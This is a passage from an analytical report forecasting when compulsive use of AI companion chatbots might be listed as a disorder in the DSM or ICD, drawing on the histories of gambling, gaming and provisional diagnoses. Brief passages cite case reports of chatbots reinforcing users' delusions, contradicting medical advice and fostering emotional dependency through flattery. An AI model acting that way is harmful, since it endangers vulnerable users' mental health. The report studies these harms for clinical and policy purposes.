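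Companies have mixed reasons to help. Two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the July 2025 version of California's bill. Listing compulsive companion use as a disorder would strengthen lawsuits, so AI companies may fight it, as the games industry fought the listing of gaming disorder. But a diagnosis could also help them present compulsive use as the illness of a few vulnerable people rather than a fault in the product.

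### Does legal action weaken the pressure for a diagnosis?

New rules on AI companions could delay recognition of compulsive use as a disorder in two ways. Campaigners and legislators can now get much of what they want without psychiatrists, so they have less reason to push for an official diagnosis. And if the rules work, fewer people will develop a problem and clinics will see fewer patients.

The history of gaming suggests that this effect is small. China and South Korea restricted play years before WHO listed gaming disorder, and demand for treatment in East Asia still helped bring about the listing. Product rules, such as requiring a pop-up notice, also don't give Owen a clinician who recognizes his problem or someone to pay for his treatment.

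The main obstacle to a listing is that most of the evidence that is high priority for the DSM is still missing, and campaigning will not produce it. The laws therefore matter more for the information they collect than for the pressure they add. California's crisis reports will add almost nothing to the evidence, but China's safety assessments and the proposed federal study could add a good deal. So could another JCOTS suggestion, that Virginia's local mental health services record crises connected with digital products.

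New rules could also make compulsive use harder to study. Researchers have to follow people for years to see how it develops, and the companions may change considerably in that time as companies limit memory, flattery or romance to comply with the law. JCOTS already warns that findings about a chatbot in 2022 may not apply to the same chatbot in 2024.

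## How long is recognition of compulsive companion use likely to take?

Compulsive companion use will probably not have a full listing in either manual by 2050, and it has about an even chance of having a provisional one by then. Clinicians should start using the residual code much sooner, because those in countries that use the ICD-11 can already apply it.

Nobody has published such a forecast, so the dates and percentages below are new estimates. They are based on three small groups of past cases: the two behavioral addictions with full listings, similar behaviors without one, and the conditions the DSM has listed provisionally since 1987. Readers who disagree with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

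### Gambling, gaming and companions on one clock

Gambling was first fully listed in the DSM and gaming in the ICD-11, which makes their recognition lags hard to compare directly, so the table measures both behaviors to the same two events. For gambling, the ICD date is 1990, when WHO approved the revision that classed it as a habit and impulse disorder. "So far" means up to December 2026.

| Starting event | Years to a full DSM listing | Years to a full ICD listing |
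|---|---|---|
| Gambling: first psychoanalytic case reports (1914) | 66 | 76 |
| Gambling: first modern state lottery (1964) | 16 | 26 |
| Gaming: first case reports (about 1982) | 44 so far | 36 |
| Gaming: World of Warcraft released (2004) | 22 so far | 14 |
| Companions: Replika opens to the public (2017) | 9 so far | 9 so far |
| Companions: ChatGPT released (2022) | 4 so far | 4 so far |
| Companions: Lin's case report (2024) | 2 so far | 2 so far |

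Estimates based on how long earlier disorders took to be recognized vary widely, depending on which disorder and starting date are used. If compulsive companion use takes as long to be recognized after Replika's opening as gaming disorder took after World of Warcraft's release, WHO will list it in 2031. If it takes as long after Lin's case report as compulsive gambling took after its first case reports, the DSM will list it in 2090.

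ChatGPT is a better starting point than Replika because far more people use it, including most of the companion users in the Elon survey. World of Warcraft is a closer match for ChatGPT than Space Invaders, because by 2004 researchers already had questionnaires for gaming addiction and a body of case reports. By 2022 they could adapt those, and later work, to chatbots. On that comparison, WHO would list compulsive companion use in 2036.

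For both gambling and gaming, most of the delay before recognition was the wait for a committee with the subject on its agenda and a manual open for revision. The DSM-III task force listed gambling six years after it began work, and WHO released its gaming entry four years after its first expert meeting. That committee work has not started for AI companions, since nobody at the WHO workshop of January 2026 was drafting an entry for the ICD.

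### The behaviors that neither manual has listed

Compulsive gambling and gaming are both now recognized as disorders. Estimating the lag from them alone leaves out proposed disorders that are still awaiting recognition and those that have been abandoned.

Compulsive buying has gone the longest without recognition. The German psychiatrist Emil Kraepelin described it in a textbook in 1915, a year after the first psychoanalytic case reports on gambling. Gambling has been in the DSM since 1980, but compulsive buying still has no entry of its own, 111 years after Kraepelin's description. When the DSM's editors created the addictions chapter in 2013, they thought there was too little research to include any behavior other than gambling. Psychiatric News' *DSM-5 Self-Examination*, a quiz for psychiatrists, lists compulsive shopping as a wrong answer to a question about which behavior the chapter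 covers.

Researchers have seriously studied internet addiction since at least 1998, when Young published on it, but 28 years later it is in neither manual. It did contribute to the recognition of gaming as a disorder, since both groups of experts started from internet use and ended with gaming. They dropped the general category partly because critics thought it lumped together very different activities.

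Social media use is the most useful comparison, because it spread faster and further than companions have. *A multidimensional measure of social networking addiction* (Luján-Barrera, Cervera-Ortiz and Chóliz, 2026) reports more than five billion active user identities by early 2024. Researchers have tested one questionnaire for problematic social media use on adolescents in 44 countries, but neither the DSM nor the ICD lists it as a disorder.

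Research on social media addiction suggests that recognition of compulsive companion use could be slow. Luján-Barrera and colleagues tested a 23-item questionnaire on 3,817 people aged 14 to 22 in Spain and Latin America. They had adapted it from the DSM's old criteria for substance abuse and dependence, and some of its items are still about something else, such as "I think I use the Internet too much". A model with one overall factor fit the answers poorly, and a model that grouped them under abuse, abstinence, lack of control and escape fit better. They left it to future research to test whether the scores are stable over time and whether the thresholds are useful in practice. Research on chatbots has much the same gaps, although researchers have been reviewing the evidence on social media addiction since at least 2011.

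Compulsive sexual behavior has been partly recognized. The WHO gave it a full listing in the ICD-11, but as an impulse-control disorder rather than an addiction. The American Psychiatric Association rejected a similar proposal for the 2013 DSM.

Estimates of the time to recognition depend on whether they include conditions that are still unlisted. Gaming took 36 years to go from the first clinical description or early research to its first full listing in either manual, and gambling took 66. Social media has gone 15 years without a listing, internet addiction 28 and compulsive buying 111. These figures exclude sexual behavior, which was not listed as an addiction.

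With all five behaviors included, the estimated chance of a listing is 33% after 36 years and 67% after 66. Only gaming, gambling and buying can be followed for 36 years, and gaming was listed by then, which leaves a two-in-three chance of no listing. Only gambling and buying can be followed for 66 years, and gambling was listed by then, which halves the chance of no listing to one in three. With only gambling and gaming included, the estimated chance of a listing would be 50% after 36 years and 100% after 66.

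Five cases are too few to give a reliable percentage. The calculation is also probably too optimistic, because it includes only behaviors that attracted a lot of research. It leaves out behaviors such as dancing and gardening, which Aarseth and colleagues worried could also be diagnosed as disorders.

### What became of the provisional listings

The DSM's provisional conditions are a larger group with a clear starting date. They also include conditions that were never accepted, because the editors listed each one before anyone knew whether it would be. *Beyond Clinical Utility*, a paper on planning the fifth edition, called the 1994 appendix a "holding tank for proposed categories".

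We count 14 conditions in the American College of Neuropsychopharmacology's reprint of that appendix (ACNP, 2000). We excluded Asperger's disorder, which was an official diagnosis in the 1994 edition, and telephone scatologia (making obscene calls), which the main text mentions as an example of a broader category. We also excluded six side effects of medication and three rating scales. The 2013 edition listed eight more conditions.

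| Condition | First provisional listing | What happened | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premenstrual dysphoric disorder | 1987 | Full listing in 2013 | 26 |
| Binge eating disorder | 1994 | Full listing in 2013 | 19 |
| Caffeine withdrawal | 1994 | Full listing in 2013 | 19 |
| Mild neurocognitive disorder | 1994 | Full listing in 2013 | 19 |
| Factitious disorder by proxy (faking illness in someone else) | 1994 | Full listing in 2013, under a new name | 19 |
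| Postconcussional disorder | 1994 | Absorbed into disorders due to brain injury | 19 |
| Minor depressive disorder | 1994 | Became an example of "other specified" depression | 19 |
| Recurrent brief depressive disorder | 1994 | Became an example of "other specified" depression | 19 |
| Dissociative trance disorder | 1994 | Became an example of "other specified" dissociation | 19 |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder | 1994 | Dropped in 2013 | 19 |
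| Postpsychotic depression of schizophrenia | 1994 | Dropped in 2013 | 19 |
| Simple schizophrenia | 1994 | Dropped in 2013 | 19 |
| Depressive personality disorder | 1994 | Dropped in 2013 | 19 |
| Passive-aggressive personality disorder | 1994 | Dropped in 2013 | 19 |
| Persistent complex bereavement disorder | 2013 | Full listing in 2022 as prolonged grief disorder | 9 |
| Internet gaming disorder | 2013 | Still provisional | 13 so far |
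| Caffeine use disorder | 2013 | Still provisional | 13 so far |
| Attenuated psychosis syndrome | 2013 | Still provisional | 13 so far |
| Depressive episodes with short-duration hypomania | 2013 | Still provisional | 13 so far |
| Neurobehavioral disorder from prenatal alcohol exposure | 2013 | Still provisional | 13 so far |
| Suicidal behavior disorder | 2013 | Still provisional, with codes for the behavior since 2022 | 13 so far |
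| Nonsuicidal self-injury disorder | 2013 | Still provisional, with codes for the behavior since 2022 | 13 so far |

Five of the 14 conditions in the 1994 appendix became official diagnoses. Binge eating disorder did so as one would hope, after a lot of research. Its criteria hardly changed in 19 years, but Timothy Walsh, who chaired the work group on eating disorders, told Psychiatric News that researchers had published more than 1,000 papers on it in that time. By comparison, Dagnino and colleagues found 37 studies of problematic AI use, few of them about companions.

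Premenstrual dysphoric disorder, which causes severe mood symptoms before menstruation, took longer, and the delay had less to do with evidence. It entered the appendix in 1987 under another name. According to *Defining Dysphoric Milk Ejection Reflex*, which uses the disorder's history as a model for defining a breastfeeding condition, the experts on the 1994 edition agreed on its symptoms, its course and the benefits of treatment. But they kept it in the appendix after much opposition and controversy. A listing for compulsive companion use could meet similar resistance from people who think it would treat loneliness as an illness.

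Good evidence did not always lead to recognition. By 2013 several studies had found depressive personality disorder to be distinct from chronic depression, but the editors still dropped it. The editors of the 1994 edition deleted sadistic and self-defeating personality disorders, which had been in the appendix of the 1987 edition and had hardly any research behind them. *An empirical examination of depressive, passive-aggressive (negativistic), sadistic, and self-defeating personality disorders* (2006) attributes the difficulty of deciding on all four disorders in its title to "a relative dearth of data."

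Of the eight conditions from 2013, only the grief disorder has become official, after nine years. The 2022 revision left the two suicide and self-injury disorders in Section III, as the social work scholar Jonathan Singer pointed out. The American Psychiatric Association's *DSM-5-TR Update* (2024) covers changes to existing entries, such as the criteria for Alzheimer's disease, and none of the other seven seems to have become official since 2022.

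### A survival calculation

The six conditions that became official took 18.5 years on average. Like the gambling and gaming lags, that figure is misleading because it ignores conditions whose recognition failed or is still pending. Statisticians include each unfinished case for the years it has been observed and exclude it from later years.

The 24 conditions in the full group are the 22 in the table and the two personality disorders that the editors dropped after seven years.

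1. In year 7 the editors dropped two of the 24, which left 22.
2. In year 9 one of the 22, prolonged grief, gained a full listing. That is 1 in 24 of the original group, or about 4%. The other 21 are 87.5% of it.
3. Seven of the 21 have waited 13 years, and nobody knows what will happen to them. They count as still waiting up to year 13 and then leave the calculation, so 14 remain.
4. In year 19 four of those 14 gained a full listing, nine lost their place, and one stayed. Assume that the seven unfinished cases will go the same way as the 14. The four successes then stand for 4/14 of 87.5%, which is 25% of the original group.
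5. The one that stayed, premenstrual dysphoric disorder, gained its listing in year 26. It stands for 1/14 of 87.5%, or about 6%.

Adding the three figures in turn gives the chance that a provisional condition has become official, which is 4% after nine years, 29% after 19 and 35% after 26. The remaining 65% of conditions lost their provisional place without getting a listing of their own.

Four of the nine conditions that lost their place in 2013 are now part of a broader diagnosis, and counting them as successes would raise the final figure to about 60%. But a patient with one of those four has a diagnosis that does not name the problem, much as Owen would under the ICD-11's residual code.

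The waits cluster at 19 years because no new edition came out between 1994 and 2013. The editors can now add a disorder at any time, so a yearly rate is a better guide to the future. The 24 conditions spent a combined 387 years in provisional status and six gained a full listing, a rate of about 1.5% a year for each condition. The eight conditions from 2013 have spent a combined 100 years in provisional status and one has gained a full listing, a rate of 1% a year. So far there is no sign that the newer system is faster, but with only one success, a true rate as high as 5% a year would not be surprising.

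A disorder can receive a full listing without a provisional one first. In 2013 the editors also gave full listings to hoarding disorder and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder (severe, frequent temper outbursts in children), neither of which had been in the 1994 appendix.

### What could shorten the wait

AI companions reached millions of people within a few years, and researchers are publishing on them much faster than they did on gaming. This should lead to an earlier proposal for a provisional listing, but it does much less to speed up a full listing, as the example of social media shows.

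Usage logs could make a bigger difference. Researchers who study relapse in gamblers mostly have to ask them about it. A chatbot company can see when someone like Owen deletes an account and comes back, and could supply years of such records in one file. These records would be evidence on the course of the problem, which is a high-priority validator, but not on the harm it does. Companies also have little reason to share them.

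Compulsive companion use could also be placed in an existing chapter on addictive disorders. Saunders (2017), in *Substance use and addictive disorders in DSM 5 and ICD 10*, notes that both manuals had widened their coverage to include gaming, although the DSM did so only provisionally. Nobody now has to persuade a committee that an activity can be addictive, as those who wanted gambling classified as an addiction did for decades. But gambling already had a diagnosis during most of that argument, so the existing chapter may save less time than it appears to.

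An online DSM with yearly updates would save some months at the end of the process, and conditions would no longer have to wait for a new edition, as binge eating disorder did for 19 years. The American Psychiatric Association already provides part of this benefit by accepting proposals at any time, but this has led to only one new diagnosis.

### What could lengthen it

A proposal today needs long-term evidence from patients, which was not required when gambling was listed in 1980. *DSM-IV and new diagnostic categories: holding the line on proliferation*, written during planning for the 1994 edition, asked whether a new category should be added before the research, to stimulate it, or after, as its culmination. The American Psychiatric Association now requires the research first for a full listing. A category can enter Section III of the manual before that research is done, but it can stay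 there for years, as gaming disorder has.

Companions also change more than games did while researchers are studying them. Someone who started playing World of Warcraft in 2004 could still play a recognizable version of it in 2018, when WHO released its entry for gaming disorder. A companion user who joins a study in 2027 may be talking to a very different product by 2030.

Muddled terms may delay recognition the most, and they are the easiest problem to fix. Inconsistent questionnaires helped keep gaming disorder out of the DSM's main text in 2013, and researchers who study chatbots are also using inconsistent questionnaires. If they did so for a few more years, a future committee would have hundreds of papers whose results it couldn't combine.

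Rapid adoption and public concern should make a provisional listing come sooner than it did for gaming. But a full listing depends on slow work with patients, and little of what has sped up since 2022 makes that work faster.

### The forecast

If an outcome happens at all, its date range in the table should contain the actual date about two times in three. The last column gives the chance that the outcome happens by the end of 2050.

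| Outcome | What counts | Likely dates, if it happens | Chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the residual code | A published clinical report or official guidance records companion use under 6C5Y | 2027–2030 | 95% |
| Provisional DSM listing | Section III, or whatever replaces it, names companion or chatbot use | 2030–2039 | 40% |
| Full ICD listing | WHO releases an entry that names it | 2036–2044 | 30% |
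| Full DSM listing | The online or printed manual has it as an official diagnosis | 2039–2058 | 12% |

A published case under the residual code requires only one clinician to use the code for a companion user and write about it. Some clinicians may already have used it this way without publishing.

The early date for a provisional listing is 2030. It assumes a six-year project, like DSM-III, starting in 2024, when the association set up its committee on the future of the manual. In May 2026, the committee was still asking members for feedback on its framework, according to Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026). The late date is 2039, 15 years after Lin's case report, because gaming gained its provisional listing 15 years after Young's 1998 papers on internet addiction.

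Of the five behaviors that needed a provisional listing (gaming, buying, internet use, social media use and sexual behavior), only gaming got one, which suggests odds of 20%. The 40% estimate for companion use is higher because Section III requires only modest evidence, and because lawmakers and researchers are already asking for a way to identify dependent users. The editors also left open the possibility of listing other internet behaviors. According to the 2013 gaming entry in DSM-5's *Conditions for Further Study*, research on other excessive uses of the internet would need to follow similar guidelines.

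The ICD dates also come from gaming. Fourteen years after ChatGPT's release is 2036. Gaming took 20 years to get from Young's papers to the ICD-11, and 20 years after Lin's case report is 2044. I put the chance of a full listing at 30%, rather than the 50% implied by WHO's having fully listed three of the six behaviors discussed here (gambling, gaming and sexual behavior), because all three were added in a full revision and WHO plans no more of those. WHO is still more likely than the DSM's editors to list compulsive companion use. It has listed conditions that they turned down, such as trance disorder and mixed depressive and anxiety disorder, which are both in the ICD-11.

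The fastest promotion from provisional status to a full DSM listing took nine years and the typical one took 19, so a provisional listing between 2030 and 2039 suggests a full listing between 2039 and 2058. The estimated chance of a full listing by 2050 is about 12%. If the provisional listing comes in about 2034, 16 years remain, and at 1.5% a year about a fifth of provisional conditions would become official in that time. A fifth of the 40% chance of a provisional listing is 8%. The other 4% allows for companion use going straight into the main text, as hoarding disorder did.

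These chances overlap, since a condition that WHO lists is also likely to interest American psychiatrists. If two thirds of the cases with a full ICD listing also include a provisional DSM listing, the chance of at least one of these listings by 2050 is 50%, which leaves a 50% chance that neither manual names compulsive companion use. By a similar calculation, the chance that neither gives it a full listing is about two in three.

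### What the forecast assumes

The figures assume that WHO keeps updating the ICD-11 rather than starting an ICD-12, that many people keep using companions, and that psychiatrists still use manuals of this kind in the 2040s. AI may make the last assumption wrong. It could make research and diagnosis much faster than today's committees work, or change companions so much that the current description of the problem no longer fits.

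If provisional conditions became official at a rate of 5% a year, which the record since 2013 does not rule out, the chance of a full DSM listing by 2050 would be about 26% instead of 12%. The other forecasts would hardly change.

The estimate also depends on what counts as a listing. The ICD-11 divides gaming disorder into predominantly online and predominantly offline forms, and a future entry for digital addictions could similarly list companion use as a form. That would count here because the entry would name companion use. An entry for "problematic internet use" that never mentioned chatbots would not count, although Owen could get a diagnosis and perhaps treatment under it. If such an entry did count, the chance of some listing by 2050 would be closer to 60% than 50%.

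In the remaining futures, neither manual has an entry of any kind. This could happen even if psychiatrists take the problem seriously. Researchers might find that most compulsive users recover when their depression lifts, or that users stop losing control once companies change the product. The evidence might also stay as patchy as it is for social media, and clinicians might keep recording cases under the code 6C5Y.

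## What would faster recognition require, and what would it cost?

If researchers began a coordinated effort in January 2027, compulsive companion use could have a provisional DSM listing by about the end of 2029 and a full one by about the end of 2035. The first date is close to the early end of the forecast, and the second is about three years ahead of it. Both dates assume steady funding, studies that go well and results that favor a diagnosis, though the results may not favor one.

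Moving fast risks a loose definition, which would label thousands of healthy users as ill, and a diagnosis is hard to remove once it is in the manual. Clinicians can also help people like Owen in several ways even if the manual doesn't list the disorder.

### The missing work, in order

The durations below are rough estimates. Where possible, they draw on how long similar work took for gaming and grief.

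| Step | Duration | What must come first | Fastest dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree on a definition | 1 year | Nothing | 2027 |
| Build and test a clinical interview | 1 year | The definition | 2028 |
| Recruit and study people seeking treatment | 1 year | The interview | 2029 |
| Follow users over time | 2 years | Recruitment | 2030–2031 |
| Run treatment trials | 3 years | The interview | 2029–2031 |
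| Repeat the studies with independent teams | 3 years | A year's experience with patients | 2030–2032 |
| Write the proposal | 6 months | All of the above | Early 2033 |
| Review and votes | 2.5 years | The proposal | Mid-2033 to end of 2035 |

These steps would take 14 years if done one after another. Running the follow-up, the trials and the replication side by side would cut that to nine. AI may speed up the analysis and the writing, but it won't shorten the two-year follow-up.

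A provisional listing needs only the first two steps and a review. The review might take a year, since the grief criteria went from the Steering Committee's first approval to the final vote in ten months. That included a comment period of a little over six weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *Diagnosis of Prolonged Grief Disorder Proposed for Inclusion in DSM-5* (2020). The rules would let experts skip the interview and submit their criteria at the end of 2027. That would save a year, but nobody would know whether two clinicians applying the criteria would reach the same diagnosis.

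A lack of funding could easily delay this schedule. In *Iterative Revision of the DSM*, Appelbaum and his co-authors warned that few research groups can run the large studies needed to validate a disorder without substantial outside funding. They also found that the revision process works best when the main groups agree before submitting anything.

### A definition and an interview

Vasiliu has suggested a tentative definition as a guide, without claiming that a distinct disorder exists. It has four features: loss of control, impaired functioning, emotional reliance on the chatbot, and continued use despite knowing the harm. Most of this matches the ICD-11's account of gaming disorder. Emotional reliance is a more doubtful requirement, for the same reason as mood modification in the six-component model. Some roleplayers might also lose control without relying on any character for support.

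The AI Psychological Research Coalition would be a natural host for the discussion. Its organizers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities at the October 2026 conference, and WHO experts attended, according to SmarterArticles. Researchers who favor an addiction model and those who favor an attachment model would both need to take part. The two rival grief groups settled on criteria within months of their workshop, but they had decades of data to argue over. A first definition of compulsive companion use would probably change once clinicians had used it with patients.

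The next task is to develop an interview that leads different clinicians to the same diagnosis. *The Clinical Consistency and Utility of ICD-11 Diagnostic Guidelines for Gaming Disorder* describes a good model. Seven Chinese psychiatrists, working in rotating pairs, interviewed 200 gamers aged 15 to 18. One psychiatrist led each interview while the other observed, and then both made a diagnosis independently.

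The psychiatrists' agreement on the ICD-11 diagnosis was moderate, with a kappa of 0.545 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But the lead interviewers diagnosed gaming disorder in 29 of the teenagers, while the observers diagnosed it in 57 after hearing the same conversations. All of the psychiatrists had taken a training course on the criteria. The fieldwork took only six months, from August 2019 to January 2020, but the paper did not appear until December 2021.

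In 2017, WHO set up a ten-step project to develop standard screening tests and diagnostic tools for gaming and gambling disorders, and planned to finish it by 2023 (Carragher, Billieux and colleagues, 2021, *Brief overview of the WHO Collaborative Project*). In January 2026, *A Synthesis of Treatment Practices, Facilitations, and Barriers* (Achab, Arango Arroyave and colleagues, 2026) still described the tools as under development, with a Swiss center taking part in the testing.

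A project on AI companions should copy much of what WHO's team is doing for gaming. The team takes advice from gamers and plans to produce its tools in several languages. It wants those tools to distinguish healthy gaming from both hazardous gaming and gaming disorder.

The order of events is a poor model, though, because WHO released the diagnosis in 2018, long before the standard tools were ready, and researchers kept inventing their own. According to *Screening and assessment tools for gaming disorder*, they had published an average of 2.5 new tools a year since 2013, and none was clearly the best.

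One year for a companion interview is therefore optimistic. It is possible only because a first version could be in one or two languages and borrow from existing tools. *Development and validation of screening tool for excessive and problematic use* describes adapting a short scale for interviewers, based on the ICD-11's gaming criteria, to gambling, social media use and other behaviors. Someone could write a chatbot version in an afternoon, but showing that it works would take much longer. If the interview took eight years, as long as WHO's tools have taken so far, a full listing would slip to about 2042.

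### Patients, follow-up and trials

*Who seeks treatment for gaming?* notes that critics of the gaming diagnosis wanted more studies of people seeking treatment. Researchers studying AI companions could use the new interview in 2029 to start with people seeking treatment for compulsive companion use, and so avoid a decade of argument about what the questionnaires measure.

The follow-up should last at least two years, because a one-year study might capture only a temporary bad period, as the unstable diagnoses in Hong and colleagues' gaming study suggest. Researchers cannot ethically leave people who ask for help untreated for that long, so they would have to learn how compulsive use develops without treatment from users who decline it or never seek it.

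Treatment trials can begin as soon as the interview works, without waiting for the follow-up study, because researchers can adapt existing therapies. The trials need about a year for recruitment, several months for therapy, a year for follow-up and the remaining time for analysis. *A flexible module-based cognitive behavioral therapy for gaming disorder*, a plan for a randomized trial, describes selecting patients with one interview to support the diagnosis of gaming disorder and another to look for other psychiatric conditions. A trial for compulsive companion use would need both kinds of interview, since a patient's main problem might be depression.

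Independent teams could start a year after the first one, once the interview has proved usable with real patients. Waiting for the first team's final results would delay the full listing by two years. But if the first team changed the criteria halfway through, teams that started early would be testing an outdated definition, as happened with much of the research on grief.

### What can start without a listing

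The cheapest measure is to ask patients about their AI use at their first appointment. A 2026 paper in JAMA Psychiatry calls these conversations "essential", according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. Shaddy Saba of New York University, who co-wrote the paper, compares them to asking about alcohol or drugs and wants clinicians to ask without judging.

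In Michigan Public's *'How are you using AI?' Your therapist should ask you that question* (2026), the psychologist Cami Winkelspecht welcomes the paper's sample questions. She had already thought of adding some to her intake form. Many of her young clients and their parents want help using AI for tasks such as brainstorming, so she would learn little from a yes to "Do you use AI?"

Patients often raise the subject themselves. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports that more than three quarters of over 1,200 psychologists surveyed had patients who discussed AI in therapy. But clinicians do not always know what to ask. The Anxiety and Depression Association of America reports that many failed to ask how much patients used AI, or in what pattern.

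Two further questions would distinguish Ruth from Owen: "Have you tried to cut down, and what happened?" and "What have you missed because of it?" A clinician could also suggest a limit. The American Psychological Association's guide advises people to cap their use so that it does not crowd out sleep, work or social contact, according to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026). This advice alone would probably not help Owen, who has deleted his account four times, but if he failed to keep to a limit, that would help his clinician recognize his use as compulsive.

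Clinicians in countries that use the ICD-11 can record compulsive use of AI companions under the residual code, 6C5Y. If health ministries asked them to add a standard note, such as "AI companion", officials could count these cases separately.

A case registry would go further by collecting the same details about each patient across many clinics. Much of what is known about chatbot harm comes from journalists. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* summarizes a review of 36 cases, all from the media, which include emotional dependency as well as psychosis and suicide. News reports favor extreme cases and seldom mention whether the person tried to use the chatbot less.

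A registry could open within months, and its patients could later join the studies planned for 2029. The registry could not show how common the problem is, because most users never see a clinician.

### Using the companies' logs

Chat logs can reveal what patients do not say. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a hospital with delusions and hallucinations. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages to a chatbot, going back three months. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) uses excerpts from a patient's conversations to show how the chatbot reinforced his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Both patients had psychosis, but reading chat logs would also work for compulsive use.

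One option is for companies to give researchers logs with the names removed. Musetti and colleagues report that scholars have already asked the games industry to do this. The logs would cover huge numbers of users, but intimate conversations are hard to make anonymous. For many purposes, the times of messages would be enough. They would show when someone used the chatbot, how long each session lasted and whether the person came back after leaving, without revealing what the person wrote.

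Patients could also donate their own logs, knowing what they were agreeing to. Researchers could then compare each log with a clinical interview, which they could not do with company data alone. But patients who badly want to stop may have few logs left, as Owen may have lost months of history each time he deleted his account. Researchers would also need logs from ordinary users for comparison.

Legal scholars, including Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*, already have concerns about how companion companies use sensitive data. According to Brinsa, in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the Character.AI app and its users' chat histories, and the deal depends on transferring the records without asking users for consent again. If so, a commercial buyer could get the records more easily than an approved researcher studying compulsive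 use.

### The cost of a loose threshold

Suppose 100,000 people use companions and 1% of them, or 1,000, have the disorder. A questionnaire with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of these 1,000. If its specificity is 95%, it also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 users without the disorder, or 4,950 people. Only about 15% of the 5,850 people flagged have the disorder.

If clinicians then interviewed each flagged person for an hour, they would spend 4,950 hours on people without the disorder, or about three years of full-time work for one person. If a clinic treated people on their scores alone, about five in six of its patients would not have the disorder.

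A specificity of 99% would cut the false cases to 990, and nearly half of those flagged would then have the disorder. Where clinicians use the questionnaire matters as much. Among 1,000 patients who come to a clinic worried about their chatbot use, perhaps 300 have the disorder. The original questionnaire would flag 270 of them and 35 of the others, so almost nine in ten of those flagged would have the disorder. That is a good reason to use such questionnaires in clinics rather than in whole schools.

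These examples are generous, because nobody knows how accurate any chatbot questionnaire is. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* (Barrios, Torales and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a Spanish version of one on 200 students in Paraguay. The questionnaire has no clinical cut-off, so anyone screening with it would have to invent one. Students with signs of anxiety scored slightly higher, but the link did not hold up after the researchers allowed for the students' backgrounds and studies.

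The choice of cut-off can change the number of people who screen positive several-fold. In *The rate of patients screened positive for gaming disorder/Internet gaming disorder*, 203 adolescent patients at a Japanese psychiatric clinic answered a ten-item gaming test. Eight of them (3.9%) screened positive under the original scoring, and 55 (27.1%) did when the same answers were scored with a modified method.

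A strict threshold also makes a diagnosis easier to defend in public. Prigerson later called the one-year rule for prolonged grief "kind of politically smart", according to The Japan Times. But a strict rule also harms some people. Under a 12-month requirement, Owen could have failed both courses before he qualified for a diagnosis. For that reason, the ICD-11's exception for severe cases would be worth copying.

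### Who pays for haste

A hasty listing would mainly harm people who do not have a disorder. Ruth might start to see her evenings as a symptom. Teenagers would be at greater risk because their parents can decide on treatment for them, and some parents of gamers chose military-style camps. Needless treatment would also take clinicians' time away from people with severe illnesses, as Frances warned.

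A diagnosis can also shift blame from the product to the user, which would harm users and benefit the companies.

This outcome is not inevitable, since governments regulate casinos even though gambling disorder is a recognized diagnosis. The risk is greater if the listing comes before rules on design, because companies could then point to treatment as the solution.

Mistakes would also be hard to undo. Appelbaum and his co-authors doubted that researchers would bother to gather the evidence needed to delete an outdated category. By then, careers, clinics and insurance rules would depend on the category.

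### Who pays for delay

Delay does the most harm to people who have already lost control of their use. Owen may pay for his own therapy or go without. In a 2016 WHO review described by Achab and colleagues, contributors from the Americas said that the lack of ICD codes for internet-related disorders limited public funding for treatment. Health ministries must plan services without figures. Researchers have a weaker case for grants, which slows the studies that a listing requires.

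A listing would remove only part of this burden. *Verhaltenssüchte in der ICD-11*, a 2020 German review of behavioral addictions, predicted that the gaming entry would encourage better diagnosis, prevention and therapy. Achab and colleagues later compared reports from Brazil, Canada, China, India, Malaysia and Switzerland for 2016 to 2024. They found that awareness and prevention had grown, but treatment was still uneven and fragmented.

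India issued treatment guidelines that follow the ICD-11 and funded a research center on addictive behaviors. Brazil had only one outpatient clinic for adults with gaming and internet problems. Most of the reports came from the same experts who had written the earlier ones, and there was no comparison with countries that had ignored the listing. The effect of the diagnosis itself is therefore unclear.

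*Five-step Guide for Media and Journalists Who Write about Gaming Disorder* estimates that roughly half of experts support using the gaming disorder diagnosis. It says some people benefit from the services a diagnosis makes available and others do not, and that nobody can yet calculate the net effect.

Harm from delayed recognition is easier to reduce than harm from hasty recognition. Intake questions, the residual code and registries can help some untreated people and supply some of the missing figures now, whereas a healthy teenager who is mistakenly diagnosed may carry the diagnosis for years. This favors listing the disorder provisionally at an early stage and fully only after the patient studies are finished.

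Even a provisional listing needs careful criteria, because researchers will build their questionnaires on them. The DSM's nine gaming criteria include tolerance and escape, which many keen players also experience, and researchers were still using the nine criteria to select patients 12 years after the listing. A provisional entry for AI companions would do less damage if it required impaired control and functional impairment from the start.
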